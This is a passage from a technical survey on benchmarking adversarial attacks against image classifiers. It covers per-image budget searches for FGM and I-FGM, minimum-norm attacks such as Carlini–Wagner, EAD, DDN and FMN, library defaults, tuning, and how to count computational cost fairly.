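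I-FGM has an additional problem. Its step size is ε/T, so a different budget sends it along a different path. In the earlier three-pixel example, two steps with an L∞ budget of 0.1 led from (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.7). With a budget of 0.2, the first step is twice as long and leads to (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). If the gradient there has the signs (+1, −1, −1), the attack ends at (0.3, 0.4, 0.8). The larger budget brightens the second pixel and returns the third to its original value, while the smaller budget returns the second to its original value and darkens the third, so we can infer little about one end point from success at the other.

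A random start, as in PGD, can also make two runs at the same budget give different results. If a run fails by chance at a midpoint, the bisection wrongly moves to larger budgets. Repeating each run and keeping the best result reduces this risk.

Now suppose that an attack succeeds only at budgets from 0.03 to 0.05 and from 0.09 up. The answer that bisection gives depends on where it starts:

| Starting budget | First runs | Bracket | Bisection approaches |
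|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.02 fail, 0.04 succeeds | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 fails, 0.16 succeeds | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 succeeds, 0.06 fails | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 succeed, 0.025 fails | 0.025 to 0.05 | 0.03 |

The attack succeeds at both budgets, but 0.09 is three times the smallest budget that works. More bisection steps would not help, because the search has already excluded the lower range of successful budgets. That range is 0.02 wide, so a grid with a spacing of 0.02 or less would always find a success in it.

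This error can also only raise the measured budget, so it makes the fixed-budget baseline look worse than it should against a minimum-norm attack. Running both searches on a small sample of images shows whether the problem is common enough to matter. It is likely to be more common in targeted attacks, where the image has to be classified as one particular class.

A compromise is to run a coarse grid from the bottom up, stop at the first success and bisect between that budget and the failure just below it. In the case with a threshold of 10/255, a grid with a spacing of 1/255 reaches its first success after ten runs, and two bisections then narrow the answer to within 0.25/255. The total is 12 runs, only two more than AttackBench's search used. This search can still miss a range of successful budgets narrower than 1/255, and it takes longer on harder images.

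### Choosing the range and the spacing

If the largest budget in a search is too small, the search records failures on images where a larger budget would have worked. The maximum in the L∞ norm is 1, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. In the other norms, the maximum depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so no change can exceed 3,072 in L1 or about 55 in L2. AttackBench's ten runs can reach 512/255 in L∞, 512 in L2 and 5,120 in L1, all of which exceed these maximums, though few images need budgets that large.

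The range also has to suit the norm. A grid from 0.01 to 1 covers every possible L∞ change to an MNIST digit but only a small part of the possible L1 changes, which go up to 784.

A grid search rounds each input's smallest successful budget up to the next grid point. If the thresholds are spread evenly between grid points, the average error is half the spacing. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance without this rounding. Suppose two attacks both need budgets averaging 0.03, but one is measured on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. Its average will come out at about 0.035, some 17% higher, although the attacks are equally strong. The experimenter can reduce this difference by using a finer grid or by rounding the other attack's distances up to the same grid points.

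An even grid is also wasteful when thresholds vary widely. A spacing of 0.001 is coarse for an image that needs 0.002 and finer than necessary for one that needs 0.3. Increasing the budget by a constant factor, such as 10% per step, keeps the relative error the same across the range. Searching from 0.01 to 1 then takes about 49 steps.

In practice, image storage limits how much precision is useful in an L∞ budget. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, which are 1/255 apart. Smaller changes exist only in the network's input and disappear when someone saves the image. Searching to within 0.25/255 still helps to compare two algorithms, but the extra precision matters little for attacks on stored images.

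### Measuring the change after clipping

The change an attack makes can be smaller than ε. One cause is clipping pixels to the valid range. For example, an image might have pixels (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) and a gradient of (2, −2, −1), whose L2 norm is 3. A targeted FGM step with an L2 budget of 0.3 changes the pixels by (−0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and gives (−0.1, 0.7, 1.0). Clipping raises the first pixel to 0, so the final change is (−0.1, 0.2, 0.1), whose L2 norm is about 0.245.

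Clipping reduces the measured perturbation size more for L1 and L2 than for L∞. The L∞ size still equals ε if just one pixel changes by the full amount, while every change lost to clipping reduces the L1 and L2 sizes. MNIST images have large black backgrounds, where clipping cancels any darkening.

Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, has random-noise attacks that rescale the noise to have the requested L2 size after clipping. It lists no such version of FGM or I-FGM, so users of those attacks have to measure the change after clipping themselves. They should also test for success on the clipped image, because the unclipped one may not be valid.

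I-FGM can also produce a perturbation smaller than its budget when its steps point in different directions. Suppose a two-step L2 attack succeeds at ε = 0.25 with both steps in the same direction, so the perturbation has size 0.25. At ε = 0.3, each step has length 0.15, and if the two steps are at right angles, the perturbation measures only about 0.21. If this run also succeeds, the smallest successful budget is still 0.25, but the larger budget has produced the smaller perturbation. An experimenter comparing distances should therefore measure every successful image in the search and keep the one closest to the original.

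### Keeping the best image from each run

I-FGM produces a new image at every step, and the last one is not always the best. In a ten-step run, the image may enter the target class at the sixth step and leave it by the tenth, so a program that checks only the final image would record a failure. Even if the final image also succeeds, the sixth may be closer to the original, because six steps of ε/10 can change the image by at most 0.6ε.

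In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues noted that many attack implementations return the last image, even if an earlier one was better. To correct this without changing the attacks' code, they wrapped each model in code that tracked every pass through it and saved the best adversarial example the attack had found.

Every attack in a comparison should use the same rule for selecting its final image. The elastic-net attack of Chen and colleagues returns the least distorted of all the successful images it has produced. An I-FGM baseline that returns only its last image is at a disadvantage against it, even if both have the same number of steps.

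Keeping the best image can also help when a bisection starts in the wrong place. In the example where the attack succeeds from 0.03 to 0.05 and from 0.09 up, suppose that I-FGM moves in a nearly straight line. With a budget of 0.08 and ten steps, each step is 0.008, so the attack passes through 0.032, 0.040 and 0.048. The final image fails, but the program has already saved a success at about 0.032. This isn't guaranteed, because the path may curve away before it reaches the range where the attack succeeds.

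FGM has no intermediate images, but an experimenter can test more points along its ray without computing another gradient.

### Recording failures and images that need no attack

If an attack fails on an image at every budget tested, the experimenter should record the distance as infinite. They should also note the largest budget tested, because a failure in a search that stopped at 0.1 is much weaker evidence than one in a search that went up to 1. Recording the largest budget as the distance would count the failure as a success at the end of the robustness curve. Leaving the image out would raise the success rate at every budget where the attack has succeeded on any image.

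An untargeted attack needs no search for an image that the model already misclassifies, because the distance is 0. In a targeted attack, the distance is 0 only if the model already classifies the image as the target class. Foolbox's *FAQ* gives the same rules.

A failure at a very large budget suggests a problem with the attack, as with the uniform grey image. Cinà and colleagues therefore recorded each attack's success rate with no limit on the perturbation.

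### Search options in attack libraries

Several libraries can do part of this search, but their defaults differ and some have changed. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) designed the attacks in their Foolbox library to tune their settings automatically, because they considered the smallest perturbation the most comparable measure of robustness. FGM, for example, computed the gradient once and then searched for the smallest step that worked, so users did not have to choose ε.

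According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documentation for version 2.3, FGM tried 1,000 step sizes up to a maximum of 1 and stopped at the first success. The iterative attacks used a binary search, with 20 steps by default, and scaled ε and the step size in proportion. For the basic iterative method, the search started at ε = 0.3 with a step size of 0.05. The two searches therefore had different precision. FGM's spacing of about 0.001 is a fifth of the median distance of 0.005 that Dong, Fu and colleagues measured for FGM on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so rounding could noticeably affect FGM's results on such a model.

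The current version of Foolbox no longer lists a search option for FGM or the basic iterative method, so users supply their own budgets. Foolbox's example script *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py* runs PGD at 13 unevenly spaced values from 0 to 1, including seven between 0.0002 and 0.003. The output shows whether the attack succeeded on each image at each budget, so the user can pick the smallest successful budget for each image. The script instead calculates accuracy separately at every budget, which can give different results from using each image's smallest successful budget if an attack succeeds at one budget but fails at a larger one. The list of budgets also jumps from 0.01 to 0.1, so an image with a threshold of 0.011 would be assigned 0.1, about nine times too large.

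Minimum-norm attacks don't need a list of budgets. According to Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, the library runs each attack once and compares the resulting distance with every budget the user supplied.

In these searches, a fixed step size can limit the perturbation before the budget does. By default, the basic iterative method in Foolbox takes ten steps of 0.2ε, so its step size is proportional to the budget. A user can set an absolute step size instead, but ten steps of 0.01 can't move an image by more than 0.1. Every budget above 0.1 then gives the same result, so searching larger values wastes runs.

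The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still has a grid search for FGM, which users turn on with `minimal=True`. `eps_step` sets the spacing between budgets, and `eps` sets the largest budget. Their defaults are 0.1 and 0.3, so the search tries at most three budgets. The smallest, 0.1, is 20 times FGM's median distance on that ordinary CIFAR-10 network. An L2 search with the same defaults would stop below RobustBench's standard budget of 0.5. Anyone who uses this option for a comparison should set both values.

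Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, has a more general tool. According to Captum's *Robustness*, its `MinParamPerturbation` class varies one parameter of any attack, either step by step or by binary search, between limits that the user sets, excluding the upper limit. Each call returns only one value. Given a batch of images, the class looks by default for the smallest value that makes the model misclassify at least one of them, so the result describes the image that is easiest to attack. The documentation therefore recommends searching one image at a time.

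Bisection is generally hard to run in batches. Graphics processors are fastest when they handle many images together, but after the first few runs each image needs a different ε. If a library accepts only one budget per call, the experimenter must process images one at a time or group those that need the same value. A grid search avoids this problem because it can use the same list of budgets for every image.

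AttackBench (Cinà et al.) tested six libraries and found that only Adversarial Library allowed a separate ε for each image in its fixed-budget attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox now accepts an array of budgets for FGM, but its documentation does not specify whether each entry applies to a different image. Adversarial Library (version 0.2.8, June 2026) labels every attack as "Minimal" or "Budget". Among its attacks on classifiers, only PGD and Auto-PGD are labeled "Budget" and need a search over ε to find the smallest budget that succeeds.

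## How other attacks adjust themselves to each input

Papers usually compare FGM and I-FGM with minimum-norm attacks, which already adjust a setting for each image. The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks tune a weight in their loss, and several newer attacks change the perturbation limit as they run. Using one ε for all images therefore puts I-FGM at a disadvantage, which is the main argument for searching for a separate ε for each image with the baselines too.

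### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Like Szegedy and colleagues before them, Carlini and Wagner minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss. They based the loss on the network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If Z(x)ᵢ is the logit of class i and t is the target class, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x₀ + δ), with every pixel of x₀ + δ between 0 and 1,

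where f(x) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₜ, 0).

The loss f is the amount by which the target class's score falls below the highest score among the other classes, and it is 0 once the target class scores highest. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w without constraints.

The right value of c depends on the image. Suppose the margin starts at 2 and falls by 4 for each unit of L2 distance, so the attack needs a distance of 0.5. At a shorter distance d, the objective is d² + c(2 − 4d), which is smallest at d = 2c. With c = 0.1, the optimiser stops at 0.2 and the attack fails, so c must be at least 0.25. If the margin on another image also starts at 2 but falls by only 1 per unit, the attack needs a distance of 2 and c must be at least 4.

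In this simplified example, a larger c does no harm. On a real network, it makes the first steps reduce the loss without regard to distance, and the optimiser can end up at an image further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the distances grew. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best distance for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% of it in 98% of cases.

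They find this value with a modified binary search, which took 20 steps in their tests of different losses. Each step reruns the whole optimisation with a new c, just as bisection over ε reruns I-FGM with a new budget. Their L∞ attack is even closer to a budget search. It penalises only pixel changes above a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by 10% and tries again. It stops when it can no longer keep them all below τ.

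Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32) across MNIST images. After tuning the starting c and the learning rate for the dataset, they also ran the attack with a limit of 100 iterations, either all at one fixed c or split evenly in a search over four values. With the hardest target class for each image, the attack succeeded on 31.7% of images with the fixed c and 69.9% with the search. Successful attacks had a larger average distance with the search (5.0 against 2.6), probably because it succeeded on harder images and had only 25 iterations for each c. A fixed c clearly handicaps this attack, much as a shared ε handicaps I-FGM.

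### The elastic-net attack

The elastic-net attack (EAD) of Chen and colleagues adds an L1 term to the same objective:

minimise c · f(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with the same limits on the pixels.

Setting β to 0 removes the L1 term and leaves the Carlini–Wagner objective. A larger β favours perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged.

The tanh substitution works poorly here, because the results barely respond to β. Chen and colleagues instead follow each gradient step with a shrinkage step, which compares every pixel with its original value:

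- If the pixel has changed by more than β, the attack moves it back towards the original by β.
- If it has changed by β or less, the attack restores the original value.

Suppose the original is the earlier three-pixel image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) and a gradient step produces (0.62, 0.17, 0.70). With β = 0.05, the first pixel moves back to 0.57, the second returns to its original value of 0.2, and the third moves back to 0.75. The L1 size of the change falls from 0.25 to 0.12. The attack also clips any pixel outside the valid range.

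EAD searches for c the same way the Carlini–Wagner attack does. Chen and colleagues used nine binary-search steps starting from 0.001 for both attacks. They kept β at 0.001 throughout their main comparisons rather than searching for a value for each image.

### Changing the radius during a run

Rony and colleagues' own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c to search for. It keeps a radius, which plays the role of ε, and changes it at every iteration. If the current image fools the model, DDN multiplies the radius by 1 − γ. Otherwise, it multiplies the radius by 1 + γ. It then takes a gradient step and rescales the perturbation so that its L2 norm equals the new radius.

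In their experiments, Rony and colleagues started the radius at 1 and set γ to 0.05. Two failures followed by two successes would change the radius from 1 to 1.05, 1.103, 1.047 and 0.995. One failure and one success together multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the radius slowly shrinks even when the results alternate. They chose γ so that 100 successes in a row would reduce the radius to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

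Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended this idea to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms. For an untargeted attack, their method (FMN) repeats four steps:

1. Compute the margin L between the logit of the true class and the highest other logit, along with its gradient. L is negative when the model misclassifies the image.
2. Update the radius:
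   - If the attack has not succeeded yet, set the radius to the current size of the perturbation plus L/‖∇L‖.
   - If the current image fails but an earlier one succeeded, multiply the radius by 1 + γ.
   - If the current image succeeds, save it if it is the closest so far and multiply the radius by 1 − γ. If the result exceeds the best distance found, use that distance instead.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers L, bring the perturbation back within the radius and clip the pixels to the valid range.
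4. Reduce γ and the step size for the next round.

At the end, FMN returns the closest successful image.

The formula L/‖∇L‖ estimates the remaining distance to the decision boundary by treating the margin L as linear. For an L∞ attack, the formula uses the L1 norm of the gradient, which measures how fast the margin can fall per unit of L∞ budget.

Here is an example for L∞, in which γ falls from 0.10 to 0.04 over the last four updates and each perturbation uses the full radius:

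| Update | Size of current perturbation | Result | Calculation | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fails, with L = 0.15 and gradient norm 5 | 0 + 0.15/5 | 0.0300 |
| 2 | 0.0300 | Fails, with L = 0.02 and gradient norm 4 | 0.0300 + 0.02/4 | 0.0350 |
| 3 | 0.0350 | Succeeds | 0.0350 × 0.90 | 0.0315 |
| 4 | 0.0315 | Fails | 0.0315 × 1.08 | 0.0340 |
| 5 | 0.0340 | Succeeds | 0.0340 × 0.94 | 0.0320 |
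| 6 | 0.0320 | Fails | 0.0320 × 1.04 | 0.0333 |

The best distance so far is 0.0340. The next image, at 0.0333, could improve on it.

Bisection over ε would run a complete attack at each of these radii. FMN takes only one gradient step at each and continues from the resulting image, so it improves the perturbation's direction while changing its size. It can also return to a radius where it failed earlier and succeed from a better position, whereas bisection never goes back below a failed midpoint. Like any gradient method, though, FMN can get stuck in a region that does not contain the smallest change.

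### APGD-min

Scionis and colleagues adapted a fixed-budget attack, Auto-PGD, in the same way. The result, APGD-min, is one of the minimum-norm attacks in their 2026 pool. It keeps Auto-PGD's gradient updates but gives each image its own changing radius, starting from the same linear estimate that FMN uses. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the smallest distance found so far, and after a failure it grows, by amounts that decrease during the run.

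The step size changes in proportion to the radius. If the radius goes from 0.035 to 0.0315, the step also becomes 10% shorter. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and restarts from the best successful image. For L2 and L∞, Scionis and colleagues changed nothing else in Auto-PGD.

APGD-min shows that a fixed-budget attack can become a minimum-norm attack with fairly small changes. A fixed-budget attack's need for a given ε is weak evidence of how well its gradient updates work, so that need alone should not count against it in a comparison.

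### The parity argument

The table below shows which settings each attack fits to the image and which are usually the same for all images.

| Attack | Fitted to each image | Usually the same for all images |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | c | Learning rate, number of iterations |
| EAD | c | β, learning rate, number of iterations |
| DDN | Radius | γ, step-size schedule, number of steps |
| FMN | Radius | Schedules for γ and the step size, number of steps |
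| APGD-min | Radius, step size | Loss, number of steps |
| I-FGM with a shared ε | Nothing | ε, loss, number of steps |
| I-FGM with a search | ε | Loss, number of steps |

With a shared ε, I-FGM is the only attack in the table that cannot adjust to how hard an image is to attack. If it needs larger perturbations than the others, the reason may be the lack of a per-image search rather than its gradient steps. Searching for ε separately for each image rules out this explanation.

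Carlini and Wagner accepted this reasoning in their own study. They searched ε for each image and target for both FGM and I-FGM, and reported the smallest successful distance. Their L∞ results, averaged over successful attacks, were:

| Images and target class | Carlini–Wagner | I-FGM | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 (42% success) |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.029 (51% success) |
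| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.015 (99% success) |

I-FGM and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time. When ε was chosen separately for each image, I-FGM came close to the new attack, and it needed smaller changes for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10. FGM remained far behind with the same kind of search, so searching ε does not make every baseline competitive.

Searching over ε in I-FGM does the same job as searching over c in the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though the experimenter adds the first search and the second is part of the attack. Both rerun an inner procedure until it finds a small change that works. If the extra runs are a concern, the experimenter should count them for both attacks. A better objection to the added search is that people use FGM because it is fast, and a search takes that advantage away. That matters when the comparison is about speed, but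 not when a paper claims that its attack finds smaller perturbations.

### What a search over ε leaves untuned

Giving two attacks the same ε does not guarantee that the baseline is strong. Defensive distillation is an extreme example. This defence trains a network on another network's probabilities in a way that makes the logits much larger, about 100 times larger in Carlini and Wagner's tests. The probabilities then round to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient of the usual loss is almost always zero. FGM multiplies ε by the sign of that gradient, so when the gradient is zero, the image doesn't change at any budget. Scaling the logits back down before computing the loss should have solved the problem, but FGM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Their own attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image.

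The loss also matters on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses inside their attack on MNIST. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in FGM and I-FGM, led to average distances 25% to 29% larger than the margin loss f, depending on how they chose the target. Cross-entropy did badly partly because its gradient is tiny near the original image and much larger near the boundary, so no single value of c suits the whole run. The gap may be smaller for I-FGM, which has no c and uses only the sign of the gradient or scales it to a fixed length.

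With the usual rule of T steps of size ε/T, searching over ε changes the step size but not its ratio to the budget. Suppose T = 10 and the gradient raises a pixel for four steps, then lowers it for six. With steps of ε/10, the pixel ends 0.2ε below its original value. With steps of 4ε/10 and clipping, it ends ε below, at the limit of the budget. A larger ε makes both changes bigger, but the shorter steps still leave most of the budget unused.

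Carlini and Wagner instead fixed the step at 1/256 for every ε in their I-FGM search. That step size is coarse for CIFAR-10, where two steps cover the average distance of 0.0078 for the easiest targets, but fine for MNIST, where the average distance of 0.19 takes at least 49 steps.

### Tuning every attack

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, introduced an attack that starts from a wrongly classified image, uses a binary search to find the boundary between that image and the original, and then moves along the boundary towards the original. To compare it fairly with other attacks, they ran every attack five times on every image for each of the attack's settings. SparseFool, which changes few pixels, had one setting, and Carlini–Wagner had 96.

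They then measured how much the tuning mattered by reducing it. With one setting instead of eight, but still five repetitions, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and their own attack each performed only about 4% worse. With one setting and one repetition, the drop was 15% to 19%. Using the same setting on all models reduced Carlini–Wagner's performance by another 16%, but their own attack's performance fell no further.

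A badly chosen value hurt performance far more. A learning rate ten times too large or too small reduced Carlini–Wagner's performance by almost 50%. PGD was less sensitive, but it also did much worse when its learning rate was too small. These results suggest that one well-tuned setting per model is usually enough.

Even a tuned attack's result can depend on a choice that the tuning search didn't cover, such as the optimiser. Brendel and colleagues ran PGD in its usual form and with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel. On a hardened MNIST network, at the same ε, accuracy was 60.1% under the usual form and 53.4% under the Adam version. On a hardened CIFAR-10 network, it was 57.1% under both. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 could have concluded that the optimiser makes no difference.

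Pintor and colleagues compared two levels of tuning directly. They either chose the best settings for each image, from 10 to 16 runs of each attack, or chose one set for the whole dataset. These are the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on a hardened CIFAR-10 network, where BB is Brendel and colleagues' attack and FAB is the minimum-norm attack that AutoAttack also uses:

| Attack | Settings chosen for each image | One set for all images | Increase |
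|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 10% |
| BB | 0.63 | 0.86 | 37% |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3% |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 17% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 28% |

FMN is ahead of DDN when settings are chosen for each image and slightly behind it when all images share the same settings. Sharing settings also moves BB from second place to joint last. Carlini–Wagner searched c for each image in both columns, but its distance still rose by 28% when all images had to share a learning rate and starting c. Some of each increase in distance probably comes from having fewer runs to choose from, which particularly affects BB because it starts from a random image.

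The choice between separate settings for each image and shared settings can matter even more in other norms. On a hardened MNIST network, BB did slightly better than FMN when each image had its own settings, changing a median of 8 pixels against FMN's 9. With shared settings, BB did much worse, needing 152 pixels against FMN's 33.

### Automatic tuning since 2023

Later work automated the choice of settings. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) was an early version, which Mura, Floris and colleagues developed further in *HO-FMN* (2024). They made FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, with three losses, three optimisers and two schedules forming 12 valid combinations. For each combination and model, they tried 32 sets of hyperparameter values. They took the first eight from a spread-out random sample and chose the rest using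 a statistical model of the results so far.

The search minimised the median distance on one set of images, and Mura and colleagues tested the result on another. They needed separate images because settings chosen on the test images could fit those images unusually well. Choosing settings individually for each image avoids this problem, because a successful perturbation is valid however the attacker found it.

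The choice of loss was important. The best combinations nearly always used the logit margin divided by a difference between logits, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. Plain gradient descent with this loss and a gradually decreasing step size was the best combination on six of nine CIFAR-10 models. This is close to the original FMN, so most of the improvement presumably came from the new loss and better settings. One of the schedules reduces each image's step size separately when that image's loss stops improving.

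Mura and colleagues tuned FMN but ran Auto-PGD mostly with its default settings, which is reasonable because its designers built it to need no tuning. When they compared how long the two attacks take to produce a whole robustness curve, they did add a search over ε for each image to Auto-PGD. The search started with a range of 0 to 32/255 and halved it five times, narrowing the budget to within 1/255.

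In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis and colleagues ran nearly all their attacks with default settings. They added random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, then used their selection procedure to choose which were worth the queries, rather than searching for one ideal configuration.

*TsallisPGD* (2026) attacks models that label every pixel of an image. The best value of one parameter in its loss varied with the dataset, model and budget, so the attack sweeps through a range of values during each run. It uses the same schedule in every test, chosen from six candidates on validation data.

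For an I-FGM baseline, the most useful example is *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), which tuned the step size separately for ordinary PGD and for its new method, using data kept apart from the test set. For five steps, the candidate sizes were ε/5, 2ε/5, 0.001 and 0.002. An experimenter can tune I-FGM the same way, trying a few step sizes, step counts and losses on a small sample for each model, and then use the best combination to search over ε for every test image.

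## Counting what each attack spends

Searching for a separate ε for each image makes I-FGM a stronger baseline but takes more computation. A single run of ten steps needs ten gradients, while ten runs of 100 steps each need 1,000. If the other attack was limited to 200 gradients, I-FGM's smaller perturbations might come from the extra computation. Comparing the attacks fairly therefore requires reporting how much computation each one used, and in which unit.

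### Four units of cost

A forward pass feeds an image through the network and returns its logits. A backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels and returns the gradient, so every gradient needs a forward pass first. Researchers measure the cost of an attack in four main units:

| Unit | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | Updates to the image | The number of passes in each update, restarts, searches for settings |
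| Gradients | Backward passes | Forward passes that only test an image |
| Queries | Forward and backward passes together | Work outside the network, differences in cost between passes |
| Running time | Everything the program does | Nothing on one machine, but it changes with the hardware, the code and the batch size |

Counting only backward passes, which compute gradients, understates the computation used by attacks that test many images between gradients. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues recorded 388 forward passes and 18 backward passes per image for VFGA, and 999 of each for σ-zero. VFGA used about 2% as many backward passes as σ-zero, but 20% as many passes in total.

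Even in a careful comparison, one attack can use about 50% more queries than another when both compute almost the same number of gradients. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) gave its new attack 51 backward passes and its rivals 50. The new attack also used 103 forward passes, compared with 102 for a rival called PMA and 53 for the versions of Auto-PGD. Adding forward and backward passes gives totals of 154, 152 and 103 queries.

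Papers differ in what they count as a query. AttackBench counts both forward and backward passes, while Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes. For an attack that makes one of each per step, their 1,000 queries equal 2,000 in AttackBench.

Leaving backward passes out of the count understates FAB's computation most, because FAB needs gradients for every output class. On a hardened CIFAR-10 network under L2, Pintor and colleagues measured 84 milliseconds per forward pass for FAB and 24 to 27 for the four other attacks. Computation outside the network also adds time. Brendel and colleagues' attack, BB, solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Under L∞ it took 61 milliseconds per forward pass on the same network, compared with 25 for FMN.

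The amount of work in a pass may also vary. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) found that much of the computation in an iterative attack is redundant from one step to the next. An attack that reused some of it would need less computation per pass than other attacks.

Running time reflects all of these differences, as well as others unrelated to the algorithm. In AttackBench, Foolbox's basic iterative method and Adversarial Library's PGD made almost the same number of passes on CIFAR-10, but the first took 692 seconds and the second took 282. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the two took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. The gap seems to come from batching, which is easier in Adversarial Library because it accepts a separate ε for each image.

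Queries are the best main unit for comparing algorithms, since they don't depend on the machine. Reporting forward and backward passes separately is better still, because readers can then weight them differently. Running time is also useful to anyone who has to pay for the computation.

### Why equal iterations are not equal cost

Suppose a paper gives every attack 1,000 iterations. I-FGM at one budget then computes 1,000 gradients, while a Carlini–Wagner attack that tries nine values of c could compute 9,000, because each value takes a full run. Restarts multiply the number of gradients in the same way and are easy to miss when they are a default setting.

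Cinà and colleagues found such a default in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its version of Auto-PGD made five random starts, while the original code and Adversarial Library made one. Under a common query limit, the extra starts left too few queries for the search over ε to reach smaller budgets. The toolbox's version had an optimality score of about 0.26 under L1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 for the original code.

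Two implementations of the same attack can also use different numbers of passes per step. The Carlini–Wagner loss depends on the difference between two logits. One backward pass can compute the gradient of that difference, but some implementations of this attack and of FAB compute each logit's gradient separately and then subtract. Each step then takes three passes instead of two, so a limit of 2,000 queries allows 666 steps instead of 1,000.

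The gap is larger for the elastic-net attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version averaged 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes, which together almost exactly reach the limit of 2,000. Foolbox's version averaged 923 of each. Every step needs at least one forward pass, so the Toolbox's version can have taken no more than 334 steps on average. Its result therefore partly reflects the implementation, not just the strength of the attack.

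### What each search costs

**FGM with a grid.** FGM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and reuses it for every budget. Each budget then needs one forward pass to test the resulting image. A grid of G budgets therefore takes one gradient and G forward passes, or G + 2 queries in total, because the gradient counts as two.

*RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes, uses this shortcut to search for the smallest FGM step that changes the class. The search takes one backward pass and 25 forward passes per image. Some of the forward passes find an upper limit for the step, and most of the others narrow the range below it.

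A program that calls FGM again for each budget recomputes the same gradient each time. In AttackBench, the FGM search under L∞ averaged 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, although one backward pass would have been enough.

**I-FGM with a grid** of G budgets needs G × T gradients when each run takes T steps, because I-FGM follows a different path for each ε. All the runs share the gradient at the original image, so computing it once would reduce 10,000 gradients to 9,001 when G is 1,000 and T is 10, but the usual count ignores this.

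**I-FGM with bracketing and bisection.** If the search makes S runs, it costs S × T gradients.

**An attack with a search over c.** With B values of c and I iterations for each, it costs B × I gradients.

Testing the intermediate images requires no extra passes, because computing each gradient starts with a forward pass that also gives the predicted class. I-FGM needs only one extra forward pass per run, to test the final image. The table assumes that the attack with a search over c tests its images in the same way but skips the final one.

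| Attack and search | Settings | Gradients | Extra forward passes | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM, grid | G = 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| I-FGM, grid | G = 1,000, T = 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| I-FGM, bracketing and bisection | S = 10, T = 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2,010 |
| Attack with a search over c | B = 9, I = 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 18,000 |

Chen and colleagues' elastic-net study used the settings in the two grid rows and the last row. The bisection row is close to AttackBench, where PGD averaged 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. Ten runs of 99 steps, with one extra forward pass at the end of each run, would give exactly those numbers.

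Bisection uses a tenth as many gradients as grid search, even though each of its runs is ten times as long. The choice of search hardly matters for FGM, because 1,000 forward passes take less compute than a single 1,000-step run of any other attack in the table.

### Gradients that cannot change the result

The I-FGM grid and the search over c appear to need about the same amount of computation, at 10,000 and 9,000 gradients. However, most of the grid's gradients usually have no effect on its result.

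A grid search that tries budgets in increasing order, with T gradients per budget, has used k × T gradients when it first succeeds at the k-th budget. Later runs use larger budgets, so they cannot lower the smallest successful budget.

The L∞ grid in the elastic-net study ran from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001. For random targets on CIFAR-10, I-FGM's average distance was 0.018, so it first succeeded at about the 18th budget on average. It reached that result after roughly 180 gradients, and the other 9,820 could not improve it. On MNIST, where the average distance was 0.227, it needed about 2,270 gradients.

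In a search over c, any of the nine runs may find a closer image, because each optimises a different objective. Not all 9,000 gradients help, but none is useless by design. A paper that reports 10,000 gradients for the grid and 9,000 for its own attack may therefore seem to favour the baseline, even though the baseline benefited from only 180 of its gradients on an easy image.

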